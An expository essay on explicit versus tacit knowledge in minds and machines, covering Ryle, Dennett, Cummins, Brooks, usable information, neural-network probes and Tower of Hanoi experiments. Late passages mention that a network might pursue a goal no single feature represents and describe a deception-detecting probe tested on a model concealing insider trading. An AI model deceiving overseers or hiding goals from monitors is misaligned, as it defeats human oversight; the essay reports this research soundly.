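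Kakas and Michael report that adding facts could help even when those facts already followed from the others. This makes sense, because the program doesn't have to derive a fact that is already stated. But their published times don't separate redundant facts from new ones, so we can't tell how much of the time saved came from the redundant facts.

They also added irrelevant events to a story. All ten questions then took longer, and the total time rose by about half, from 841 to 1,268 seconds. They say that this had no significant impact, but it is a fairly large slowdown for a program that tries to ignore anything irrelevant to the question.

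The results for general laws were mixed. When an elephant moves, its rider moves too. One can state this directly as an effect of moving, or let it follow from the rule that a rider is always in the same place as the animal. The program took 160 seconds to answer ten questions with direct laws and 882 seconds with as many indirect laws as possible, but two questions accounted for 690 of the 882 seconds, and the indirect version was faster on four of the ten. Stating laws both ways sometimes worked as well as direct laws alone, and sometimes worse than indirect laws. Kakas and Michael say the result depended mostly on how many further indirect effects the added laws could set off.

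Adding a law that seems redundant can also change the conclusions. Suppose the description contains the rules that riders share their animal's position and that animals in different places can't be riding each other. If the elephant moves, these rules allow the rider either to move with it or to come off and stay behind. Adding the direct law that the rider moves too removes the second outcome, because the program gives that law priority.

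## The view that much knowledge is better left implicit in skill and learned connections

A system that stores its knowledge as sentences also needs the ability to use them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that this ability can't consist of more sentences. People who would rather leave knowledge in skills or trained networks still draw on his argument.

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacks the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then following it. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly. He may not recall the right maxim when he needs it, or he may not see how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too.

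Ryle finds the same regress in a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the sentence "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". The pupil accepts it but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, so the teacher needs another sentence to connect the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on forever. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, not knowing an extra fact.

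Some philosophers still think that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Carl Ginet's reply to Ryle. When we leave a room, we act on our knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without putting that knowledge into words. If people can use facts without consulting them, Ryle's regress never starts. This is a good reply to his claim that there are two distinct kinds of knowledge. But it leaves in place the point that matters most for representation, which is that a person or program must at some point act on what it knows without looking up how.

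The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out a rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. They steer towards the side they are falling to, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve has to be inversely proportional to the square of their speed, so at twice the speed the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who learned it couldn't calculate fast enough to use it. Stating a rule, then, may not help anyone to follow it. But Polanyi did manage to state this one, so recognising a face, an example he shared with McCarthy and Hayes, is a stronger case of knowing more than we can tell.

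Hubert Dreyfus thought that common sense was a skill of this sort. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats his example of someone choosing a dinner party gift who may consider flowers but never considers twenty cans of tuna. Dreyfus doubted that any list of facts could give a computer this ability. Language models now choose sensible gifts without such a list, so he was too pessimistic about computers, though he may have been right that a list of facts would not be enough.

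But skill doesn't always exclude deliberate thought. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2019) draws on experiments to argue, against Dreyfus, that chess players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game.

### Dennett's three kinds of representation

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes him as saying that a system represents something explicitly only if it contains a physical structure with that meaning and a mechanism for reading it. The system represents implicitly whatever follows logically from its explicit representations, much as in Levesque's account of belief.

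Dennett's example of tacit representation is the pocket calculator described earlier. Spitzer contrasts it with one that looks up each answer in a stored table, where the entry "2 + 2 = 4" would be explicit. Dennett's argument applies Ryle's regress to machines. He thought that explicit representations depend on tacit ones, since something has to read the explicit ones, and its ability to read can't always come from reading something else.

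Dennett admitted that he had defined "tacit" only loosely. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but it would be odd to say they tacitly represent them. Chandler suggests that the difference lies in function, since a calculator's wiring is there to get sums right but a planet's motion has no purpose. Spitzer applies a similar test to the female cricket, which has a tube in her body that helps her find a mate by transmitting songs at her species' frequency. Evolution presumably selected the tube for this job, so Spitzer counts it as a tacit representation, even though the cricket stores no description of the song.

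### The chess program and its queen

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. But the rival program contained no statement like "I should get my queen out early".

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several ways a program can have information without representing it. One is the flow of control, the order in which the program carries out its instructions. Suppose a program that diagnoses faulty circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified that the power supply works. Whenever it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be working, though nothing in its memory records this.

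The chess program's habit could arise in the same way, even from a rule that seems likely to hold the queen back. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and goes on to more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If the designer had the middle of the game in mind and made "acceptable" depend heavily on aggression, few opening moves by lesser pieces would qualify, and the program would keep reaching the queen far too early.

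Information can also depend on a program's surroundings. Cummins could direct someone to his house using only left and right turns and a count of intersections and houses. The directions lead to one place, but nobody could work out where without following them on the ground or on a detailed map. Similarly, good opponents might exploit a chess program's poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board until only its queen can protect its knights. Cummins thinks it would be misleading to say that this program wants its queen out, because that is the opponent's goal.

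Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, move the queen out". In Cummins's view, even this program would not believe it should do so, and carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Chandler would instead say the program has a tacit desire. When the program contains this explicit instruction, the programmer can correct the fault by deleting a line. Otherwise, the programmer has to find out how several reasonable-looking parts combine to produce the habit.

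### Robots that use the world as their model

Rodney Brooks built robots on similar principles at MIT in the 1980s. Earlier robots typically used their sensors to build a model of their surroundings, and a central program reasoned about the model to decide what to do. Brooks instead used layers of simple behaviours, each connected directly to sensors and motors. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

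In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks describes a robot called Herbert that collected empty drink cans from offices. One behaviour drove it towards anything that looked like a table. Near a table, a second behaviour was more likely to detect a can, and it turned the robot to face the can. The arm reached out when it sensed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Each part responded to what the others had changed in the world, without exchanging messages about tables or cans. Brooks concluded that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and complete.

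However, it is a model only of what the robot can sense now. In a 1991 reply to Brooks, Kirsh objected that many activities, such as taking precautions against a future event, depend on things that can't be sensed. Herbert still showed that a robot can manage a fairly complicated errand with very little stored information.

### Learning instead of building knowledge in

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in computers, made a related argument about AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook these programs as computers became cheaper. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* quotes his explanation that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex",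 so people should stop looking for simple ways to describe them.

Chess is good evidence for this. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, a leading program that then judged positions using chess knowledge its developers had written in. But Sutton's lesson is about what people should build into a system, and it doesn't settle whether a system that learns for itself should store what it learns explicitly.

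Sun (2026) argues in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that explicit reasoning compensates for what a simplified model leaves out, so richer learned models need less of it. Human drivers at a junction can't track every vehicle, so they rely on a traffic light, which reduces the scene to one of three colours. Self-driving cars that predicted one another's paths accurately could work out directly whether it was safe to go.

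This explains traffic lights better than it explains reasoning in general. Sun accepts that no amount of reasoning can recover a distinction that the model has dropped. Reasoning can also be necessary when no information is missing. Go players can see the whole position, and AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had a very good learned model of the game. DeepMind rated its playing strength at 3,055 Elo when it chose moves with its network alone, and at 5,185 when it also searched through possible continuations.

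Researchers who study the inside of neural networks disagree about how much of a network's knowledge is tacit. They have found many directions in a network's activity that correspond to recognisable features, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some have hoped that a complete catalogue of these features would reveal everything the network knows, including anything dangerous.

The essay that quotes Sutton, written by a Google DeepMind researcher in 2024, disputes this hope. The researcher accepts that networks represent many things explicitly but doubts that they represent everything this way. A network's knowledge of how a knight moves might be spread across several circuits, none of which represents the rule explicitly. If AlphaZero prefers one move after searching hundreds of moves ahead, the reasons may exist only in the search as a whole. By the same reasoning, a system could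 pursue a goal that no single feature represents.

Readers of the essay replied that tacit knowledge is hard to distinguish from explicit features that people can't interpret. The author suggested looking for a structure that clearly has a function in the network but doesn't correspond to any single direction. In a later review, the author wrote that the essay should have been more confident, because a feature for a concept doesn't explain how the network understands the concept. This argument, a version of Ryle's regress, shows that some of the network's knowledge must be tacit, but not that a dangerous goal would be tacit.

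### Knowledge that serves only one procedure

The main objection to leaving knowledge implicit is that knowledge built into a procedure usually can't be used for other tasks. Cummins offers some of the best support for this objection, although he thinks cognitive science has neglected inexplicit information. In his example, an expert faced with an appliance that won't start might follow the rule "if it doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice might instead believe that an appliance won't start unless it is plugged in, and work out from this what to do. The rule is faster, but the belief is useful in more situations. Someone who wants to make sure a blender can't start while they clean its blades can use the belief to decide to unplug it, but the rule wouldn't help them.

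The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith based her theory of child development on this contrast. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she argued that children first master a skill as a procedure that they can only run as a whole. They then re-encode the knowledge in it more explicitly, first so that other parts of the mind can use it, and eventually so that they can talk about it. A beginner at the piano may be able to play a piece only from the start, but with more practice can begin in the middle, change the order and improvise variations. Karmiloff-Smith argued that this re-encoding often begins only after the child performs well, so failure can't be its cause.

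In a 1990 study, Karmiloff-Smith asked children between about four and eleven to draw a house, and then a house that doesn't exist. Even the younger children drew ordinary houses fluently. For the impossible house, they mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left something out. Older children also moved parts around and added things from other drawings, such as wings. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the younger children could adjust the procedure but couldn't interrupt it to insert something new. When she asked some five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads, they typically drew two heads and then gave each its own body.

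Later experiments weakened this conclusion. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997) found that young children could draw a two-headed man after seeing a picture of one. So the younger children in the original study may have had trouble imagining what to draw, as well as changing how they drew it. Older children probably do use their knowledge more flexibly, but the drawings alone don't show that re-encoding is the reason.

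### How defenders of implicit knowledge reply

Defenders of implicit knowledge can accept that re-encoding happens and still treat the skill as basic. Ryle pointed out that people reasoned well before Aristotle wrote down any rules of logic. Logicians found the rules by studying good reasoning, and a pupil who has memorised them may still argue badly. Karmiloff-Smith thought that the original procedure remains available after re-encoding, for use when speed matters.

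Explicit ideas can also make performance worse. In an earlier experiment, Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks, some of them heavier at one end, on a narrow bar. Children of four or five often balanced the uneven blocks by feel. Many six-year-olds placed every block at its midpoint, and when the uneven ones fell, they decided that those blocks couldn't balance. They had formed a general idea that was useful for most objects, but they trusted it more than what they could feel. Children of eight or nine succeeded with both kinds. Karmiloff-Smith saw the six-year-olds' mistake as a step towards a better theory, so the result can also support the case for making knowledge explicit.

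Sun replies that people need explicit rules, specifications and explanations even if the cars drive without them. A city can't write laws about the internal activity of a car's neural network, and a pedestrian can't inspect it. Sun adds that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the computation inside the car. That is reasonable for a pedestrian who only needs to know when to cross. But an engineer who wants to know why a car failed to stop needs an explanation that is true of that car, and if the car's knowledge is entirely tacit, it may be impossible to provide one.

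## Whether explicitness lies in the form or in the reader

Judging how much of a network's knowledge is tacit requires a test for when knowledge is explicit, and researchers use two very different tests. Under the first, information is explicit if some part of the representation stands for it. Under the second, it is explicit if a given reader can obtain it almost immediately.

Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, traces the dispute among philosophers of mind. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought explicitness lay in the form. In their view, the belief that it is raining is explicit if the believer's brain contains a symbol with that meaning, much as a page can contain the sentence "It is raining". David Kirsh, Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin thought it lay in the reader. Clark and Clapin held that even knowledge spread across a neural network's connections, with no separate symbol for any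 of it, could be explicit if the network could use it easily and in various ways. Dennett's definition requires both a structure and something to read it.

### Counting the reader's computation

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, asked which properties of written words make their content seem explicit. A word has a definite place on the page, keeps its meaning when moved, and means something definite. Its meaning is also directly available to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh treated availability as the most important property, writing that explicitness concerns "how quickly information can be accessed".

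Kirsh measures how explicit information is by how much computation a particular reader needs to extract it. The numeral 5 is a more explicit way to write five than "the fifth root of 3125", which is more explicit than "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125". But someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall both roots immediately, so for that person they are nearly as explicit as the numeral.

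Putting something into words doesn't always make it explicit. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence. It means that police whom other police police also police police. Most people have to work through the grammar to get this meaning, even though they know the sentence's only word. The same structure is easier to see in "Cats dogs chase eat mice", which means that cats chased by dogs eat mice.

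If we measure explicitness by how much computation a reader needs, we still have to decide where explicit ends and implicit begins. Kirsh counted information as explicit if a reader can extract it in constant time, meaning that the work doesn't grow with the size of the representation. By this criterion, oddness is explicit in a decimal number, because we can tell it from the last digit even if the number has a thousand digits. Divisibility by 3 is implicit, because we usually check it by adding up all the digits, which takes longer for longer numbers.

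In base ten, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, but the usual test for divisibility by 3 is to add up all the digits. In base nine, a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its last digit is 0, 3 or 6, but it is odd exactly when its digits add up to an odd number. The same reader has to do different work in each base, so the form still matters even if we measure explicitness by the reader's work.

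Hadley (1995), in *The "explicit-implicit" distinction*, objects that the constant-time requirement is far too strict because it excludes virtually every sentence of ordinary language, presumably because sentences can be arbitrarily long and longer ones take longer to read. Hadley also denies Kirsh's claim that our ordinary intuitions about "explicit" and "implicit" contradict one another. He offers definitions that preserve most of these intuitions, so that researchers can still ask whether people's beliefs and rules are explicit, as supporters of symbolic models and of neural networks did in the late 1980s.

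The objection about sentences is a good one, and the criterion is hard to repair. If we let reading time grow in proportion to length, sentences count as explicit, but so does a name in an archive shelved by student number, where archivists have to check the files one by one. If we instead allow more time for longer sentences but not for larger collections, even a name in an archive sorted by name doesn't count as explicit, because doubling the number of files adds one more look to each search. Kirsh's scale seems more useful than any sharp boundary on it.

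### Having information and being able to use it

Steiner rejects both of the main tests. He thinks Fodor's test is unrealistic about brains, where groups of neurons overlap and none seems to serve a single symbol. He objects that Kirsh, Clark and Clapin describe what a system can access but not what it contains. For instance, the visual system works out many things about a scene that clearly affect what a person sees but that the person can never report or use for anything else. Ease of access also fails to distinguish a fact someone is thinking about from one they could easily recall but aren't thinking about.

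By Steiner's definition, information is explicit at a given moment if a distinct structure is present whose function is to carry it. Two such structures can share some neurons, but not all. A network's connections store many things at once, so they represent none of them explicitly, although they influence what the network does.

This definition suits people who want to know how a system works. If a chess program moves its queen too early, for example, its programmer cares whether a particular line of code causes this, because deleting that line would fix it. For reasoning, it matters more what the reasoner can use, and a structure can be present without the reasoner being able to use it. Much of the dispute seems to come from using the word "explicit" for both purposes.

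An intermediate position still requires some structure to carry the information but allows degrees of explicitness. Its supporters cite Karmiloff-Smith's work, in which children's knowledge seems to become available for more purposes in stages, and research on learning without awareness. In Arthur Reber's experiments, people learned to judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules, though they couldn't state the rules. David Shanks and Mark St John replied that people might have relied on something simpler that they could report, such as which pairs of letters were common. Whether knowledge looks explicit can therefore depend on what the experimenter asks.

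A broader definition treats knowledge as explicit to the extent that it can be combined with whatever else is relevant. People who have just chosen a password can spell it out. After typing it for a year, some can enter it in a second but can't say it without moving their fingers. Their knowledge of the password has become less explicit because they can use it for less. Similarly, squeezing a new feature into old code can make a program do more but make its parts harder to reuse. This definition works well for comparing two states of the same knowledge, but it makes complete explicitness almost unattainable, since nobody can list every future use.

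### Knowing something for one purpose

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) propose that a description of what people know should specify the task they are using the knowledge for. In their main example, Jack rarely sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Whether we say that Jack knows who lives in 23-H or that he doesn't, we predict one of his answers wrongly. Elga and Rayo instead use an "access table", which lists the information available to him for each task.

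| What Jack has to do | Relevant information he can use |
|---|---|
| Give the apartment number for a name | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Give the name for an apartment number | None |

Elga and Rayo apply the same idea to the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people get stuck, although they know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. In Elga and Rayo's view, solving the puzzle lets people use information they already had for a new purpose. This is close to Abramsky's account of what we gain from a computation, except that Elga and Rayo specify the purpose.

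The tables can also describe skills. One patient with brain damage couldn't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but she could post the card through the slot without error. Most cyclists start a right turn by steering left, but when asked how they turn, they tend to say they start by steering right. They ride well even though the rule they state is false, whereas Polanyi's cyclists couldn't state the rule they followed.

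An access table doesn't show whether people had stored the information or worked it out on the spot. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether it comes from a warehouse or a printer. They therefore side with the view that explicitness lies in the reader. They have trouble deciding how finely to divide the tasks, because a table with a separate row for every question would only list what someone does. They want enough rows to account for the person's behaviour and few enough to keep the description systematic, but they have no exact rule.

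*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a 2025 reply, raises a different objection. In Elga and Rayo's account, each row includes everything that follows from the information in it. Suppose a student doing an exercise can see that one formula implies a second and that the second implies a third. The row for that exercise must then include the fact that the first implies the third, but the student may not see this.

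The reply explains such failures by how a system processes its representations. Its example is a hypothetical machine that tries to transform one formula into another within a time limit. The machine manages each of the two short steps but runs out of time on the long one, so it behaves like the student. This explains failed deductions better, but it requires details of the machinery that we seldom have for people and that Elga and Rayo deliberately leave out.

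Extra processing can also make some information harder to get. The reply discusses a machine, described by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that receives two whole numbers. One part detects whether the first number is odd, and another does the same for the second. Together their results determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't report this until a third part is added to combine them. If that becomes its only output, users can no longer learn from it whether the first number is odd. Marr saw this trade-off in every representation.

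### Measuring usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Yilun Xu and colleagues define a measure of how much a particular reader can get from a signal. The reader is a set V of predictors, such as everything a certain kind of network could learn to do. Each predictor takes a signal X and gives probabilities for Y, the thing we want to know. Its penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the true answer, so the penalty is zero when p is 1 and one bit when p is ½.

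Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve with the signal, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without it. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V has to include the option of ignoring the signal, so usable information is never negative.

Suppose someone wants to send a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They encrypt it with a random key, leaving the bit alone if the key is 0 and flipping it if the key is 1. The signal contains both the encrypted bit and the key.

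| Encrypted bit | Key | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The signal determines the message, so the mutual information between them is one bit. Suppose a simple reader can only give each symbol a weight, add the weighted symbols to a fixed number, and turn the total into a probability that the message is 1. Without the signal, its best prediction is ½, with a penalty of one bit. To do better with the signal, it needs high totals in the last two rows and low totals in the first two. But the two pairs of rows have the same combined total whatever the weights, so any change from ½ that improves the prediction in one row worsens it in another. A confident mistake also raises the penalty more than an equally confident right answer lowers it. The reader therefore does best by always predicting ½, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

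If a program first applies the key and passes on the result, the same reader sees the message itself and can always identify it correctly with certainty, so the usable information is now 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Intermediate values are possible too. Suppose the program garbles one message in ten and the reader gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever it receives. Compared with guessing ½, the reader gains about 0.85 bits on each correct message and loses about 2.32 bits on each garbled one, for an average gain of 0.53 bits.

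The data processing inequality still holds despite such gains, which Xu and colleagues describe as violating it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The inequality is about mutual information, which is what usable information becomes when V contains every possible predictor. In the example, the mutual information is one bit both before and after decryption. The program only does the decryption that the reader couldn't do, and a reader able to apply the key could have used the whole bit from the start.

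Usable information, unlike mutual information, can depend on direction. For a reader with limited computing power, two large primes can carry more usable information about their product than the product carries about them, because multiplying is easier than factoring. Usable information can also be easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for readers that aren't too flexible, the error in an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples roughly halve it. Each score applies to one reader and one question, and anyone who averages over many questions has to decide which to include.

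Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, found that the usable information in product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, seems to have increased for an AI model but hardly at all for human readers. They studied more than six million listings. The AI model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether to select or pass over products, and the researchers trained a smaller language model to predict its decisions with and without the listing's text. Listings created after the release of ChatGPT contained 0.143 bits more usable information about these decisions than earlier ones, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study of human readers found little or no change.

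This means only that the AI's choices had become easier to predict from the text, not that the AI selected more products. Sellers may have written for machines on purpose or copied successful listings, and the data can't distinguish the two.

### Reading a feature out of a network or a brain

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a feature out of a neural network's activity or a brain recording. For example, to find out whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, researchers run text through it and record one layer's activity for each word. They train the probe to predict each word's part of speech from this activity, then test it on new text.

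A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activity and compares it with a threshold. It is the same kind of reader as the one that couldn't decrypt the bit. Researchers often prefer it because the next layer of a network also begins by taking weighted sums, so whatever a linear probe can read is probably easy for the network to use.

A more powerful probe's success is harder to interpret because the probe may compute the feature itself. A probe with an extra layer could learn to combine the encrypted bit with the key, and so predict the message perfectly from a network that had only copied its input. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network had decrypted the message. The data processing inequality also implies that no layer can carry more information about a word's part of speech than the input text does, so a probe with no limits would do at least as well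 on the raw text.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict the labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On one layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a probe with an extra layer both got about 97% of parts of speech right. On the random labels, the linear probe got about 71% right and the larger probe about 93%. The larger probe's high score on parts of speech was therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe was nearly as good at learning arbitrary answers.

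Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers should count how many bits it takes to describe both the probe and the labels to someone who already has the network's activity. A probe that has to memorise a lot then scores badly even if it is accurate.

Another control compares the layer with a simpler source, such as the word without its context. If Z is the layer's activity and B is the simpler source, the information that the layer adds for a reader V is

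I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z).

If a word alone reveals its part of speech, a probe on the layer will have close to zero gain over a probe on the word, even when the layer probe is very accurate.

These controls don't show that the network uses the feature. Researchers can test that by removing the part of the activity that the probe relies on and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes.

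Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, discuss the same problem in brain research. They imagine recording a person's brain activity while the person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Some activity may predict ripeness well only because all the ripe apples are red. The experimenters can check by using a variety that is sometimes ripe while still green. If the activity carries no information about ripeness among apples of the same colour, it probably represents colour.

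Even activity that tracks ripeness may have spilled over from another area and have no effect on the decision, so Pohl and colleagues also ask whether the rest of the brain uses it. One way to find out is to change the activity directly. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated neurons in monkeys' brains that respond to movement in a particular direction, and the monkeys became more likely to judge that dots on a screen were moving that way.

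A probe shows that information is explicit for the probe. Whether it is explicit for a brain or network depends on what the other parts of that system can read. Unlike a probe, the monkey experiment can test this.

Recent work often chooses the reader to suit the purpose. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) judges representations by what later models can use, because a layer may carry a lot of information about a feature but encode it in such a tangled way that very little of it is usable.

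Others use probes as monitors. In 2025, researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research trained a linear probe on a language model's activity to detect deception, using simple examples of honest and dishonest answers. They then tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe flagged at least 95% of the deceptive ones. If a monitor's answers are right, it hardly matters whether the probe finds the feature or computes it. Whether it still works in situations unlike its training examples matters much more, and the researchers concluded that it wasn't yet reliable enough to be a robust defence.

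## Why some forms help people more than equivalent ones

To find out why one form works better for people than another, researchers keep the problem the same, change only its form and compare the results. It can be hard to isolate the cause this way. In Blake and colleagues' experiments, the Euler and Venn diagrams differed in several ways at once, and any of these could have caused the gap in results.

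A better form could help people by leaving them less to work out, removing distractions, or resembling something they already know. Much of the evidence on which of these matters comes from a puzzle and from questions about medical tests.

### One puzzle in several disguises

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and, in its small version, three disks of different sizes. The solver has to turn one arrangement into another by moving one disk at a time from the top of a pile, without putting it on a smaller one. There are 27 legal arrangements, and no two are more than seven moves apart.

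Psychologists have retold the Tower of Hanoi as stories about monsters. In Monster Move, three monsters of different sizes pass around three globes of different sizes. A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger one, and no monster can pass a globe to one that has a larger globe. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change, and no globe can change to the size of a larger monster's globe. Here the monsters correspond to the disks, and the three globe sizes correspond to the pegs. Every legal move in one puzzle has a counterpart in the others, so counting arrangements, as Amarel did, would suggest they are equally hard.

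People find the Tower of Hanoi much easier than Monster Change, an equivalent problem. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, cite average solution times from 1977 of under two minutes for the Tower of Hanoi and half an hour for Monster Change. Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared more versions in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985). The hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with pegs and disks.

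They attributed the difference to the load on memory, and *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) describes how that load arises. To check a move in Monster Move, the solver sometimes has to remember the size of one monster's globe while looking at another's. In Monster Change, the solver also has to imagine the globe's new size first. The researchers briefly showed people single moves and asked whether each was legal. People tended to answer more slowly when they had to imagine more.

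These delays were too short to account for the huge differences in solving time, which came from difficulty planning. People began with a long series of slow moves, many of them illegal, that left them as far from the goal as when they started. They then finished in about a minute, whichever version they had, so the versions differed mainly in how long the first phase lasted. Kotovsky and his colleagues concluded that people couldn't plan even two moves ahead until practice had made the rules easier to remember. A few extra things to keep in mind could therefore stop people from planning at all, whereas in Larkin and Simon's pulley problem the work a form required was the sum of its steps.

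Kotovsky and Kushmerick built this explanation into a program with room for about five items in its working memory. At first, the rule in Monster Change about which size a globe can change to took up all five places, while the corresponding rule in Monster Move took up four. Each time the program broke a rule, it had a chance of learning it, which cut the rule's load to one. The program made roughly as many legal and illegal moves as people did. Its choices of moves correlated with theirs at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. These results are weaker evidence about why Monster Change is harder, because the researchers set the chance of learning a rule at 60% in Monster Move and only 30% in Monster Change.

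Lewis and Spoor put more weight on familiarity. Disks, like ordinary objects, keep their size and stay where people put them, so anyone can picture the result of a move. People have little experience with objects that change size on request. Lewis and Spoor point out that when Kotovsky and his colleagues gave some people model monsters with balloons to inflate, those people took 19 minutes on average, while a control group took 14. If people's main trouble was remembering the current arrangement, the models should have helped.

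In Lewis and Spoor's own experiment, people who could change the globes by clicking on a screen solved Monster Change in about half the time of people with pencil and paper. They could see a change instead of imagining it. But only six people used pencil and paper, and they took 42 minutes on average, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The two explanations also overlap, since imagining an unfamiliar change adds to the load on memory.

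The globes in Monster Move never change size, so unfamiliar changes can't explain why it is hard. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) had 37 people solve twelve problems in each of three versions, all on similar screens. Monster Move was still the hardest and the Tower of Hanoi the easiest. They think this is because people can infer most of the Tower's rules from the display but have to learn all of Monster Move's.

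### Putting the rules into the objects

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested this idea by moving rules out of the instructions and into the objects. They asked students to imagine a waitress rearranging three customers' orders according to these rules:

1. Move only one thing at a time.
2. Move a thing only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest thing in a place.

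*The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991) reports average results for eighteen students who each played three games with the same three rules. Each game needed at least seven moves. When the game used oranges on plates, students had to memorise all three rules. When it used rings on poles, they didn't have to remember the third rule, that only the largest object in a place can be moved, because the largest ring was always on top. With full cups of coffee, they also didn't have to remember the second rule, that an object can't be moved to a place that holds a larger one, because a small cup placed on a larger one would make the coffee spill.

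| Objects | Rules to memorise | Seconds | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The difference between the oranges and the cups is reliable, but the difference between the rings and the cups could be chance. Every error broke a memorised rule, not one built into the objects. The rings made this inevitable, since nobody can take the bottom one off first. Students could have put a small cup on a large one, but none did. Like Polanyi's cyclists, few of them could state the built-in rules they had followed.

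The cups may also have helped people find a good plan. Once the smallest object is in its final place, the rest of the puzzle is easy. With the cups, 16 of the 18 students put the smallest object in place first, compared with 11 with the oranges and 10 with the rings. So the objects probably did more than save people the effort of checking moves.

Zhang and Norman then varied the number of rules, adding a fourth that the smallest and largest things can't share a place unless the middle one is there too. A rule reduces the number of legal moves, which could make a puzzle easier, but people also have to remember it. To compare puzzles of different lengths, they divided each solution time by the minimum number of moves needed.

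| Rules in force | Seconds per necessary move, rules memorised | Seconds per necessary move, all but rule 1 built in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 21.5 | 9.0 |
| All four | 18.5 | 12.5 |

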